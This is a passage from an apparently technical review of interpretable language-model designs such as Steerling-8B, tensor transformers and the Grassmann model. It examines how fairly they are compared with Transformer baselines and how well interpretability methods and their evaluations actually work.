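Here the exponents moved the other way, so the fitted gap shrinks. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the ratio of the losses by 2.3 percent for next-token models and by 4.3 percent for diffusion models. The extra compute needed to match an ordinary model also shrinks. If a next-token model with the module needs twice as much compute at one budget, the formulas imply that it needs 1.44 times as much when the ordinary model's budget is ten times larger. For diffusion models, the factor falls from 2 to about 1.09. Guide Labs describes the result as "the same slope and a small constant gap", but that is inconsistent with these exponents.

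If the trend continued, the module would eventually make models better at predicting text, but the design gives no reason to expect that. Madsen and colleagues offer a more ordinary explanation. Every model in the study had the same list of concepts regardless of size, so the module made up 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest model, compared with 4 percent in Steerling. The small models with a module therefore performed unusually badly for their compute, which makes the later improvement look steeper than it is.

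Steerling's loss supports this explanation. Extending the fitted line to Steerling's compute predicts a loss of about 2.25, but the actual loss was 2.72, so the steep improvement evidently did not last. A more flexible formula, in which the loss levels off, came closer, predicting 2.61. That formula has a problem too, because it puts the lowest achievable loss well below that of ordinary models (1.19 against 1.86 for next-token models), though with very wide margins of error.

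Madsen and colleagues also tested a narrower range of compute than their abstract suggests. The abstract describes three orders of magnitude, but the budgets in the appendix span a factor of 17 for models without the module and 31 for models with it. The two ranges overlap by only a factor of ten, and Steerling used almost 250 times as much compute as the largest budget. The evidence counts against a growing penalty within the tested range, but it does not establish that the penalty is constant, and the penalty at Steerling's size remains unknown.

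## Comparing these designs fairly with a well-engineered Transformer

Steerling-8B has no baseline that is identical except for lacking the concept module. Most other designs have a Transformer baseline, but some developers matched it on number of parameters, some on training text and some on training time. The same design can look better or worse than a Transformer depending on this choice.

### What to hold equal

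Comparing models at equal parameter counts favours designs that use each weight several times. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures, including the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. With 283 million parameters it reached a loss of 1.67, while an ordinary Transformer with 223 million reached 1.75. But the Universal Transformer needed 2.4 times as many operations as that Transformer and trained almost six times as slowly. An ordinary Transformer with 738 million parameters reached 1.61 using about a quarter more operations than the Universal Transformer. Dragon Hatchling also reuses its weights in every layer, so its good results at equal parameter counts come from comparisons that favour it in the same way.

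Training two models on the same text favours the one that uses more compute per token. A larger model usually learns more from that text, but it needs more compute to process each token.

Matching computation avoids both problems but does not account for memory. A Switch Transformer has many alternative feed-forward layers and sends each token through only one of them. Tay and colleagues' version with 2 billion parameters had a loss of 1.66. It used only 11 percent more operations than the 223-million-parameter Transformer but had to store nine times as many parameters. Operation counts also do not reflect differences in speed. Hardware processes the scattered weights of a weight-sparse model far more slowly than solid blocks of weights.

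Comparing models trained for the same amount of time accounts for speed, but the result depends on the software as well as the design. Engineers have spent years optimising the code for softmax attention, and a new layer starts without that advantage.

A popular model may need more computation in use than in training. If training takes one unit of computation and use takes nine, a design that doubles only the training computation raises the total from 10 units to 11, while one that doubles only the computation in use raises it to 19. Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models need far more computation for both. For other designs, the comparison depends on the length of the text. A bilinear attention head, for example, saves memory only on long texts.

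#### IsoFLOP sweeps

Developers also have to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and the amount of training text. By a common approximation, training takes six operations per parameter per token. A budget of $6\times10^{18}$ operations can therefore train 50 million parameters on 20 billion tokens, 100 million on 10 billion, or 200 million on 5 billion. The loss is lowest at an intermediate size, because a very small model can't make full use of so much text and a very large one is trained on too little. The best size may differ between two designs, in which case a comparison at a single size can favour either one.

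An IsoFLOP ("equal number of operations") sweep allows a fair comparison. Researchers train each design at several sizes with the same compute budget, record the lowest loss, and repeat this with other budgets. Plotted against compute, the lowest losses form one curve per design, and the horizontal distance between two curves shows how much more compute one design needs to reach the same loss. Madsen and colleagues did this for Steerling's concept module, but the other interpretable designs do not seem to have been tested this way.

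### Turning a gap in loss into computation

Without a sweep, one can still estimate how much computation it would take to close a gap. As an illustration, suppose that the loss of both designs falls with training computation $C$ as

$$L(C)=a\,C^{-0.05},$$

with a larger $a$ for the interpretable design. If its loss is higher by a fraction $g$ at equal computation, it needs

$$(1+g)^{1/0.05}=(1+g)^{20}$$

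times as much computation to catch up. A loss 2.5 percent higher then takes about 1.6 times the computation, and a loss 8 percent higher about 4.7 times.

The exponent is realistic, since Madsen and colleagues fitted −0.053 and −0.060 to models without a concept module. With an exponent of −0.060, the two factors are 1.5 and 3.6. In the formula, one percent of the loss corresponds to 22 percent more computation. This agrees with *Training nGPT*, which equates one percent of the loss with 20 to 25 percent faster pretraining.

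However, the formula lets the loss fall all the way to zero, which is impossible because text is partly unpredictable. A more realistic version adds a floor $E$:

$$L(C)=E+b\,C^{-\beta}.$$

Suppose the floor is 1.7 and the ordinary model's loss is 3.0. With $\beta=0.115$, the loss falls equally steeply under both formulas at that point. If the interpretable model's loss is 2.5 percent higher, at 3.075, it has to reduce the part above the floor from 1.375 to 1.3 to match the ordinary model. That again takes about 1.6 times the computation, and closing an 8 percent gap takes 4.4 times.

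The floor matters much more for better models. If the ordinary model's loss is 2.0, closing a 2.5 percent gap means reducing the interpretable model's loss above the floor from 0.35 to 0.3. That takes 3.8 times the computation, and closing an 8 percent gap takes about 41 times. A design that stays the same percentage behind as models improve therefore needs a growing multiple of computation to catch up. If the design raises the floor itself, extra computation can't close the gap completely.

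### A current recipe

The developers of CRATE, Dragon Hatchling, the Backpack and the weight-sparse models all used Transformers modelled on GPT-2, from 2019. Most developers have since changed several parts of that design. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a baseline built from parts now standard in open models such as Llama and Qwen. This baseline marks positions by rotating queries and keys, uses SwiGLU and RMSNorm, and lets several attention heads share keys and values.

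Changes made to the Transformer since GPT-2 can matter as much as the performance gaps between Transformers and interpretable designs. In Shazeer's experiments, replacing ReLU with SwiGLU lowered the loss by 2.4 percent, which the simple formula equates to using about 1.6 times the computation. A design that only matches GPT-2 may therefore be well behind a current Transformer.

Some improvements to the Transformer would also help an interpretable design, and a fair comparison applies them to both. Others conflict with the design. For instance, rescaling queries and keys to a standard length raised the average test score of Zhao and colleagues' models from 48.3 to 48.8 percent, but adding this step to a tensor transformer means it is no longer a polynomial.

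### Equal tuning and the Grassmann model

The baseline also needs as much tuning as the new design, and the attention-free model in Zhang's (2025) *Attention Is Not What You Need* shows how much this can matter. Zhang argues that attention is hard to interpret because it produces a separate weight for every pair of tokens in every head and layer, and no small set of quantities summarises these weights.

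Zhang's Grassmann model instead compresses each token's vector to 32 numbers and pairs the token with others at fixed distances of up to 16 positions. If the compressed vectors of a pair are $u$ and $v$, the layer calculates

$$p_{ij}=u_iv_j-u_jv_i\qquad\text{for all } i<j.$$

These 496 numbers, called Plücker coordinates, describe the plane that contains both vectors. For example, $u=(1,2,0)$ and $v=(0,1,1)$ give the coordinates $(1,1,2)$. Replacing $u$ with $u+v=(1,3,1)$, which lies in the same plane, gives $(1,1,2)$ again. The design is named after the Grassmann manifold, the space of all such planes. A linear map turns the coordinates back into a full-width vector, and a learned gate mixes the result with the token's own vector.

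Because the distances are fixed, there is no attention pattern to explain, but a layer also can't use a word more than 16 positions away. The coordinates are simple polynomials, but the layer then rescales them and applies a sigmoid gate, layer normalisation and an ordinary feed-forward layer. Because of these steps, nobody can analyse the whole model exactly from its weights. Zhang suggests studying how the coordinates change from layer to layer but leaves this to future work.

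Zhang trained Grassmann models with 13 and 18 million parameters on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, and reports perplexity 10 to 15 percent worse than that of similar Transformers. The larger model's perplexity was 261.1, against 235.2 for the Transformer, which is 11 percent worse in perplexity but 1.9 percent worse in loss. The Grassmann model also took longer per training step than the Transformer on texts of up to 256 tokens, although its computation grows more slowly with length.

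(Zhang's description pairs each token with later ones, which would reveal the token that the model has to predict. Perplexity would then be close to 1, so the code presumably uses earlier tokens.)

The research site alphaXiv repeated the experiment and published its models as *Attention Is Not All You Need* (2026). Its best Grassmann model reached a perplexity of 244.6, and its best Transformer 168.7. The Grassmann model was 6 percent better than Zhang's, but the Transformer was 28 percent better, which suggests that the original gap was small largely because the baseline was weak. The new gap of 45 percent doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture either, because the best Transformer used texts of 256 tokens and the best Grassmann model texts of 128. The Grassmann model did better on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with 71.3 percent correct against the Transformer's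 66.7.

### Changes that failed to transfer

Improvements that inventors report in their own experiments often don't appear in other people's. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) reimplemented more than 40 proposed changes in one codebase. They kept the training settings fixed and held either the number of parameters or the number of operations roughly constant. Most changes did not help. Most of those that did were minor, such as SwiGLU, made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase the team was using.

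Errors in the reimplemented code are an unlikely explanation. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. Unsuitable settings are a more plausible explanation. To test this, the team tried 25 more configurations of the Universal Transformer, which had a loss of 2.40 against the baseline's 2.18. Zhao and colleagues count 23 of the 25 as failures.

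Tay and colleagues found that the best architecture can also change with size. The Evolved Transformer, found by automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the ordinary Transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) but a higher one at the largest (1.55 against 1.49). The ordinary Transformer improved fastest with scale of all ten architectures. The Performer, an early form of linear attention, improved much more slowly. When it grew from 224 to 739 million parameters, its loss fell only from 2.23 to 2.16, while the Transformer's fell from 1.75 to 1.61. Polynomial attention might also improve slowly, since it can use the same reordering of multiplications, but this evidence isn't decisive because newer linear attention with gates works well in very large models.

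Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer changes, in models with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 23 billion tokens. They first trained the baseline three times from different random starts. Its average score on 12 tests ranged from 48.2 to 48.5 percent, so differences of that size can be chance. Making 19 comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold also gives a 62 percent chance of at least one false success, so they applied a stricter threshold. Only two changes passed. One of these, a rearrangement of the normalisation layers, then failed to train at three billion parameters in all three attempts.

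The study also tested differential attention, which Riggs had intended as a stronger baseline for his tensor transformers. It scored 47.8 percent, slightly below the ordinary baseline, so it may not be stronger.

However, using the same settings for every design may favour ordinary Transformers, because engineers developed those settings for them. The design that failed at three billion parameters might train well with different settings. Some changes that did badly in this study had helped in much larger models, according to their inventors. A fairer procedure would give each design the same number of trial runs to find its best settings, then repeat the final run several times.

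### The measured gaps side by side

The table covers language models built or modified to be easier to interpret, with one comparison for each. Losses are on text the models had not seen in training.

| Design | Largest model | Compared with | Held equal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear feed-forward layer | about 500M | SwiGLU | Target loss | Almost no extra data |
| Tensor transformer | about 500M | Softmax and SwiGLU | Target loss | 4% more data |
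| CRATE | 81M | GPT-2 style | Depth, width, data | Loss 11% higher (3 layers) |
| Derived attention only | 182M | GPT-2, 124M | Training text | Loss 2.2% higher |
| Dragon Hatchling | 1B | GPT-2 style | Parameters, data | None or slightly better |
| Dual-Stream, Kronecker | 29M | Dense two-stream model | Depth, width, data | Loss 2.5% higher |
| Prototype Transformer | about 40M | LLaMA style | Depth, width | Loss 4.1% higher |
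| Fuzzy logic in a quarter of each feed-forward layer | 125M | GELU layers | Parameters, data | Loss 0.1% higher |
| ParityTransformer | 1.3B | Dense Transformer | Roughly equal loss | About 8 times the compute |
| Weight-sparse Transformer | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Dense Transformer | Ability | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |
| 8 active neurons per layer | Five layers | Dense Transformer | Loss | Feed-forward layers 8 times as wide |
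| Sparse attention | 7B | Original OLMo-7B | Starting model | Loss 2.1% higher |
| Backpack | 170M | Transformer, 124M | Roughly equal perplexity | 37% more parameters |
| Steerling-8B | 8B | Six open models | Approximate size | Test average 11% lower |
| Grassmann model | 18M | Transformer, 17M | Data, approximate size | Loss 1.9% higher |

These figures can't be used to rank the designs. The Dual-Stream figure, for example, leaves out the performance lost by splitting the stream, which Kerce and Fox measured separately. CRATE's figure comes from a three-layer model because Bai and Ma compare the losses of their larger models with GPT-2's only in graphs. By the simple formula, CRATE's 11 percent gap corresponds to about eight times the computation. But CRATE also had fewer parameters than its baseline, so its design may account for only part of the gap.

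The designs with the smallest gaps mostly leave much of the Transformer unchanged. The notable exception is the tensor transformer, which replaces both kinds of layer and still appears to need little extra data. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write that such models "perform comparably to standard transformers". The main evidence for language models that replace both kinds of layer is Riggs's experiment, with one reported run per design.

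### What equal loss leaves untested

Two models with the same average loss can differ in what they can do. In Tay and colleagues' experiments, a large Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the network, had a lower loss than a smaller ordinary Transformer (1.69 against 1.75). But after fine-tuning, it scored 67.1 on the SuperGLUE language-understanding tests, while the ordinary model scored 74.0.

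Zhao and colleagues found a much larger discrepancy when they changed attention. Sigmoid attention replaces softmax with a sigmoid for each score, so each weight is independent of the other positions, as in bilinear attention. Its loss was only 2.4 percent higher than the baseline's, but its average test score was 32.2 percent, compared with 48.3 percent for the baseline and roughly 30 percent for guessing. Such a low score is surprising for a model that predicts text almost as well as the baseline, so the implementation or the testing may have been faulty. Still, the result is a good reason to run such tests on tensor transformers, which Riggs compared mainly by their loss.

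The same study shows that attention weights don't have to sum to one. Softpick, which subtracts the average weight from each softmax weight and sets negative results to zero, scored highest at 1.2 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues think Softpick works because it can still concentrate weight on a single position. Squared attention is less able to do this, so it may be weak at exact lookup even if its average loss is good.

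That weakness matters more in long texts, and Qin and colleagues' polynomial models already showed it when extracting facts from documents. Zhao and colleagues trained on texts of only 1,024 tokens and Zhang on at most 256, so neither study can show how well a design finds one sentence in a long report.

Reasoning over many steps can also magnify small differences in per-step accuracy. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, it completes 50 steps correctly 61 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, this falls to 36 percent. A small difference in average loss doesn't show whether a model makes more of these errors.

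After pretraining, developers also train their models to follow instructions and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Steerling's instruction-following version had a deficit of 26 percent, compared with 11 percent for the base model, although the tests and competitors differed somewhat. Nobody seems to have reported how the designs in the table compare with Transformers after reinforcement learning for reasoning. A model must generate enormous amounts of text during that stage, so a design that generates slowly is more expensive to train as well as to use. Further training could also change what a channel or concept represents, so researchers would have to check its meaning again.

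### Whether leading models use such designs

No leading model with a published architecture seems to use one of these designs. In their 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues describe the decoder-only Transformer, which predicts each token from earlier ones, as the predominant framework for state-of-the-art models. Kimi K3's linear attention does not count as one of these designs because its gates rule out exact polynomial analysis. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the full architectures of their strongest models, so outsiders can't rule out that one of these models uses an interpretable component. Among public models, Kimi K3 still has 350 times as many parameters as Steerling-8B.

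## Whether transparent mathematics makes a model easier to understand

An interpretable design may be worth a somewhat higher loss if people understand the resulting model better. But understanding a model can mean three things: analysing its equations exactly, having an explanation that is faithful to what it computes, or using an explanation to predict what it will do. A tensor transformer largely allows exact analysis, yet Riggs could not interpret one the size of GPT-2 small. A faithful explanation can also be too long to use, and one that is easy to use may be wrong.

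### What a person can follow

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation from its input and parameters in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and step has an intuitive explanation. The third kind, algorithmic transparency, concerns training. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but nobody can prove this for modern deep networks.

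Most interpretable language models are designed to be decomposable, using sense vectors, labelled concepts or neurons with few connections. CRATE's derivation doesn't show which weights training will produce, so it doesn't provide algorithmic transparency, though it may appear to.

Exact equations do not make a model simulatable. With 512 inputs, each output of a bilinear layer is a sum of 131,328 different products, each with a coefficient determined by the weights. A person who needed five seconds per product would take 182 hours to calculate one output for one input. Keeping only the ten most important eigenvectors would reduce this to about seven hours. Understanding the layer also depends on whether its coefficients follow a simple pattern. If the layer added up the squares of its inputs, its table of coefficients would be just as large, but one sentence would describe it. An exact formula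 helps a reader if it has a short description, which the algebra does not guarantee.

Lipton argued that linear models, lists of rules and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because large ones can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Individual weights can also be misleading. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and immune deficiency.

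### Questions that stay hard when the formula is known

A formula too long for people to work with might still be useful if software could quickly answer questions about it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how hard such questions are to answer for simple classifiers whose inputs are each 0 or 1.

A linear classifier with three binary inputs accepts if $3a+2b+2c\ge4$, so it accepts when $a$ and $b$ are 1 and $c$ is 0. Setting either $a$ or $b$ to 0 is the smallest change that reverses this decision. The smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision is $a$ and $b$ together, because $c$ then makes no difference. One can also ask how often the classifier accepts when only some inputs are fixed. With $a=1$, it accepts three of the four combinations of $b$ and $c$. These answers are easy to find with three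 inputs, but a hundred inputs have $2^{100}$ combinations. In the table, "fast" means that the time grows only as a power of the model's size. For the other entries, no known method is fast in all cases.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear classifier | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses a decision | Fast | Fast | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Smallest set of inputs that guarantees a decision | Hard (NP-complete) | Fast | Harder still ($\Sigma_2^p$-complete) |
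| Number of accepted combinations | Fast | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

ReLU networks do worst overall, as one would expect. But neither trees nor linear classifiers are the easiest on every question, and counting is as hard for a linear classifier as for a network. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computational difficulty is the right definition of interpretability.

Combining simple models can also produce one that is hard to explain. Finding the smallest set of input features that guarantees a prediction is easier for one linear classifier than for one decision tree. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) finds the opposite for ensembles, where the task is harder with linear classifiers than with trees, even when the number of models is fixed.

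Sums of separate contributions have similar limits. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) analyses models that add up one function per input. If each input has a short list of possible values, software can tabulate every function and quickly check whether a given subset of the inputs guarantees the model's decision. If the inputs are continuous and the functions are ReLU networks, this check is intractable. A Backpack's sum doesn't fit the first case, because the weight of each word's senses depends on the whole text.

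How hard it is to find the input that maximizes a bilinear layer's output depends on which inputs are allowed. Among all vectors of length one, the answer is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, which standard software finds quickly. If every entry must be 1 or −1, the problem is NP-hard, because it includes max-cut, the problem of dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A language model's inputs also come from a fixed list, so finding the text that most strongly triggers a response may be hard even for someone who knows every coefficient.

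Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, found that many versions of circuit search are intractable, even in shallow networks and even when an approximate answer is enough. These results all concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to search. But a method that finds circuits quickly generally can't guarantee that they are the smallest or the right ones.

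### Smaller circuits and the pruned vision models

Researchers compare models by the size of the circuits they find. A small circuit can mean that few parts of the model carry out a behaviour, but it can also mean that the circuit reproduces the model less accurately, or solves the task by a rule the full model doesn't use, as Drori found in weight-sparse models. The comparison also depends on whether researchers count connections or nodes, since deleting connections can leave just as many nodes to understand.

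In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), Siyu Zhang found this pattern in image classifiers. Zhang removed 70 or 90 percent of the weights from DeiT-III, a trained vision Transformer, and trained it further to recover accuracy. For each of 100 classes, such as "American alligator", Zhang then searched for a small set of nodes that reproduces the model's decision about that class when all other nodes are fixed at their average values.

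To make the circuits comparable, Zhang required each one to reproduce its model's decisions, including mistakes, rather than the correct labels. Zhang also limited normalisation to stop it from amplifying the remaining nodes, a problem Drori had found too. Finally, Zhang trimmed the circuits until they all matched their models equally well.

The pruned models' circuits contained about a third as many weights as the original's at 70 percent sparsity and a ninth as many at 90 percent. But they contained about 15.8 percent of the model's 74,160 nodes at both levels, compared with 15.0 percent for the original. The circuits had fewer weights only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. The remaining weights also split more clearly into separate groups, so anyone who looked only at the weights would have thought the pruned models were simpler.

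The circuits did identify weights that mattered for their classes. In a model pruned without further training, restoring the deleted weights inside each class's original circuit reversed 93 percent of the damage to the classes. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42 percent.

Pruned models are also more fragile, which may have made their circuits larger. With a random tenth of the nodes held at their averages, the original model kept 76 percent of its accuracy, the 70-percent-sparse model kept about half, and the 90-percent-sparse model kept almost none. Still, none of the alternative settings Zhang tried made the pruned circuits clearly smaller.

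This doesn't contradict the small circuits found in OpenAI's language models, which were sparse for much of their training. Zhang suggests that a network can organise its computation around sparsity while it learns, whereas pruning removes connections after the computation is organised. Nobody has tested this explanation by training the same vision model with sparse weights from the start. Until someone does, the number of zero weights is weak evidence that a model's computation is simpler.

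### Automatic scores for explanations

Many researchers score explanations as Bai and Ma did for CRATE. One language model describes a unit, and a second tests the description. In a version called simulation, the second model predicts how active the unit is at each token. In detection, it picks out the passages that activate the unit, and in fuzzing, it judges whether marked tokens fit the description. All three give high scores to units whose activity is easy to describe. A neuron that responds to city names can get a perfect score even if nobody knows how it affects the output.

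The test items can also give away the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring a model's features. Passages that activated a GPT-2 feature had 1.9 marked tokens on average, and the others had 3.6. A rule based only on the number of marks was 96.9 percent accurate when it was given the number in the non-activating passages, and a similar rule without that information was 90.5 percent accurate. The language models that read the explanations were 83.8 percent accurate, and guessing would give 50 percent.

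Chen found no sign that the language models relied on the number of marks, and does not claim that published rankings are wrong. But 84 percent is unimpressive if a rule can score higher without using the explanation. When Chen removed such clues from a simulation test, predictions made with the right explanation had a correlation of 0.33 with the true activity, compared with 0.01 for those made with the wrong one. The explanations therefore contained real information, but not much.

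*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that sparse autoencoders often scored about as well on Transformers with random weights as on trained ones, so even an untrained model can produce a high score.

Small differences in scores are unreliable too. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the texts, the sample of examples, the model that writes the explanations and their wording. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the type of autoencoder did. For simulation on one model, the random choice of examples accounted for 59 percent of the variation and the type of autoencoder for less than 7 percent. The ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance.

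Larger differences are more convincing, especially with a good control. The sparse model from Korznikov and colleagues scored 87 percent, compared with 61 percent for a dense model with the same loss. A dense model with equally wide feed-forward layers scored 67 percent, so the extra width explains little of the improvement.

### Predicting the effect of a change

Researchers can test an explanation more directly by changing something inside the model and checking whether the output changes as predicted. For example, "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". To test a claim about where the model stores the name it is about to produce, researchers can replace that part of the internal state with its value from a run on another sentence, then check whether the model predicts the other sentence's name. The share of cases in which it does is called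 the interchange intervention accuracy.

This test depends on a map that translates the network's internal vectors into the steps of the proposed algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. Their maps reached 100 percent accuracy on the task with names even when the language models had random weights and had learned nothing. Allowing only linear maps prevents this, but requires assuming that the network stores the information linearly.

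Designs with fixed units have an advantage here because someone can, for example, set a Backpack's sense vector to zero without first searching for a map. But the agreement can be trivial, as it is for the terms of Steerling's final sum, so Guide Labs treats agreement and accurate description separately in its five conditions.

### Studies with people

Automatic measures are mostly substitutes for asking people. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) calls human evaluation the gold standard and considers language-model judges valid only to the extent that they agree with people. In human evaluations, participants might pick the word that doesn't belong in a list, or say which of two images strongly activates a unit.

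These studies are slow. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people initially took part in a test of two units from an image autoencoder, and the test took 25 minutes on average. At that rate, one person would need about 1,700 hours to study the 8,192 neurons in a single feed-forward layer of Korznikov and colleagues' model. Researchers therefore test few units, and the ones they choose can make the model seem easier to understand than it is. The two units in this study were among the most active, and each had a clear subject, tree branches for one and bodies of water for the other. Choosing units at random would make the test fairer.

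*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) comes closer to measuring whether people can predict a model. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about what a written formula outputs and how it behaves as one of its variables changes. A similar study of language models would need a control group that sees no explanation of the model, since most English speakers can guess that "mind" follows "Please keep that in".

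Nobody seems to have published a study that tests whether people can predict an interpretable language model's behaviour better than an ordinary Transformer's. The people who rated Steerling's concept names did not predict what the model would do. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI researchers, who used a model's bracket-counting circuit to correctly predict its mistakes on long lists. But they were experts studying one simple circuit in their own model.

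### The case for explaining ordinary Transformers

Researchers are also getting better at explaining ordinary Transformers, which reduces the need for new designs. Many had assumed that feed-forward neurons were a poor basis for circuits, so they used learned dictionaries instead. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, show that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by using the feed-forward layer's output, where the last matrix has already mixed the neurons together. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the output's entries.

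They closed the remaining gap with a better estimate of how much each neuron matters. For a given text, their method holds the attention weights, gates and normalisation factors fixed, much as Elhage and colleagues did with attention. One backward pass through this simplified model then gives each neuron's contribution to the answer. In tests of subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and removing them nearly eliminated it. Circuits of autoencoder features were no smaller.

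The researchers also asked a version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These 23 neurons fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single neuron was usually enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

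In their survey of interpretable designs, Gao and colleagues object that tools applied after training rely on approximations of the model. That objection is weaker here because the circuits consist of the model's own neurons and the researchers tested them in the original model. The result also weakens the case for using 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for sparse weights.

But a circuit with few neurons may still be hard to read. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they also selected the connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 to preserve just over 80 percent of the behaviour. OpenAI's quote circuit has nine connections, though its task is simpler. Each neuron may also be hard to interpret. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which studied the older model Claude 3 Sonnet, randomly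 chosen neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts and were significantly less interpretable than randomly chosen autoencoder features.

### What holds beyond the tested data

Arora and colleagues checked their agreement circuits on 40 new sentence pairs for each of four sentence patterns. This is good evidence about similar sentences, but a rare phrase could activate other neurons and change the answer. Adolfi and colleagues distinguish between circuits that are faithful on known inputs and those that are faithful on all possible inputs. Tools that rely on examples can't guarantee that a circuit is faithful on all possible inputs.

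Exact analysis from the weights can provide such guarantees, but this is an argument only for polynomial models. Researchers had to run CRATE, the weight-sparse models and Steerling on text to learn what their parts do, so explanations of these models can fail on new text too. Even for polynomial models, the guarantees so far cover comparisons between networks and limits on approximation errors, not a readable account of what a language model does.

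### Using each approach to check the other

Interpretability tools can also describe the wrong computation on data they were trained on. A cross-layer transcoder is a second network that imitates a model's feed-forward layers with sparse features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model, that a transcoder can represent a multi-step calculation as a sum of one-step shortcuts. Its outputs still match the model's, so the mistake is hard to notice when nobody knows the model's true computation.

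Korznikov and colleagues propose using interpretable models to test interpretability tools. For any input, they know which eight neurons are active in each feed-forward layer of their sparse model and which vector each one adds to the output. They trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct one layer's output, and a transcoder to predict that output from the layer's input. They gave both tools the correct number of dictionary entries and of active entries, which researchers would not know for an ordinary Transformer.

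The transcoder reproduced the layer's output with a normalised error of 0.01, and the autoencoder with 0.038. But the average cosine similarity between a neuron's true vector and the closest learned one was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder, so both tools got many of the neurons' vectors wrong despite reproducing the output well. The layer does use these neurons, though they may not be the best units for explaining this small model of children's stories.

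The team also trained a dense layer to imitate the sparse one and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse neurons. This gives researchers an example of superposition in which they know the original parts.

Tools for ordinary Transformers can also test interpretable designs. For example, a simple classifier trained on the activity of Steerling's "sports" concept could show whether it also contains information about gender. In polynomial models, researchers can also measure the error in an estimate from sampled inputs by comparing it with an exact result, such as tensor similarity.
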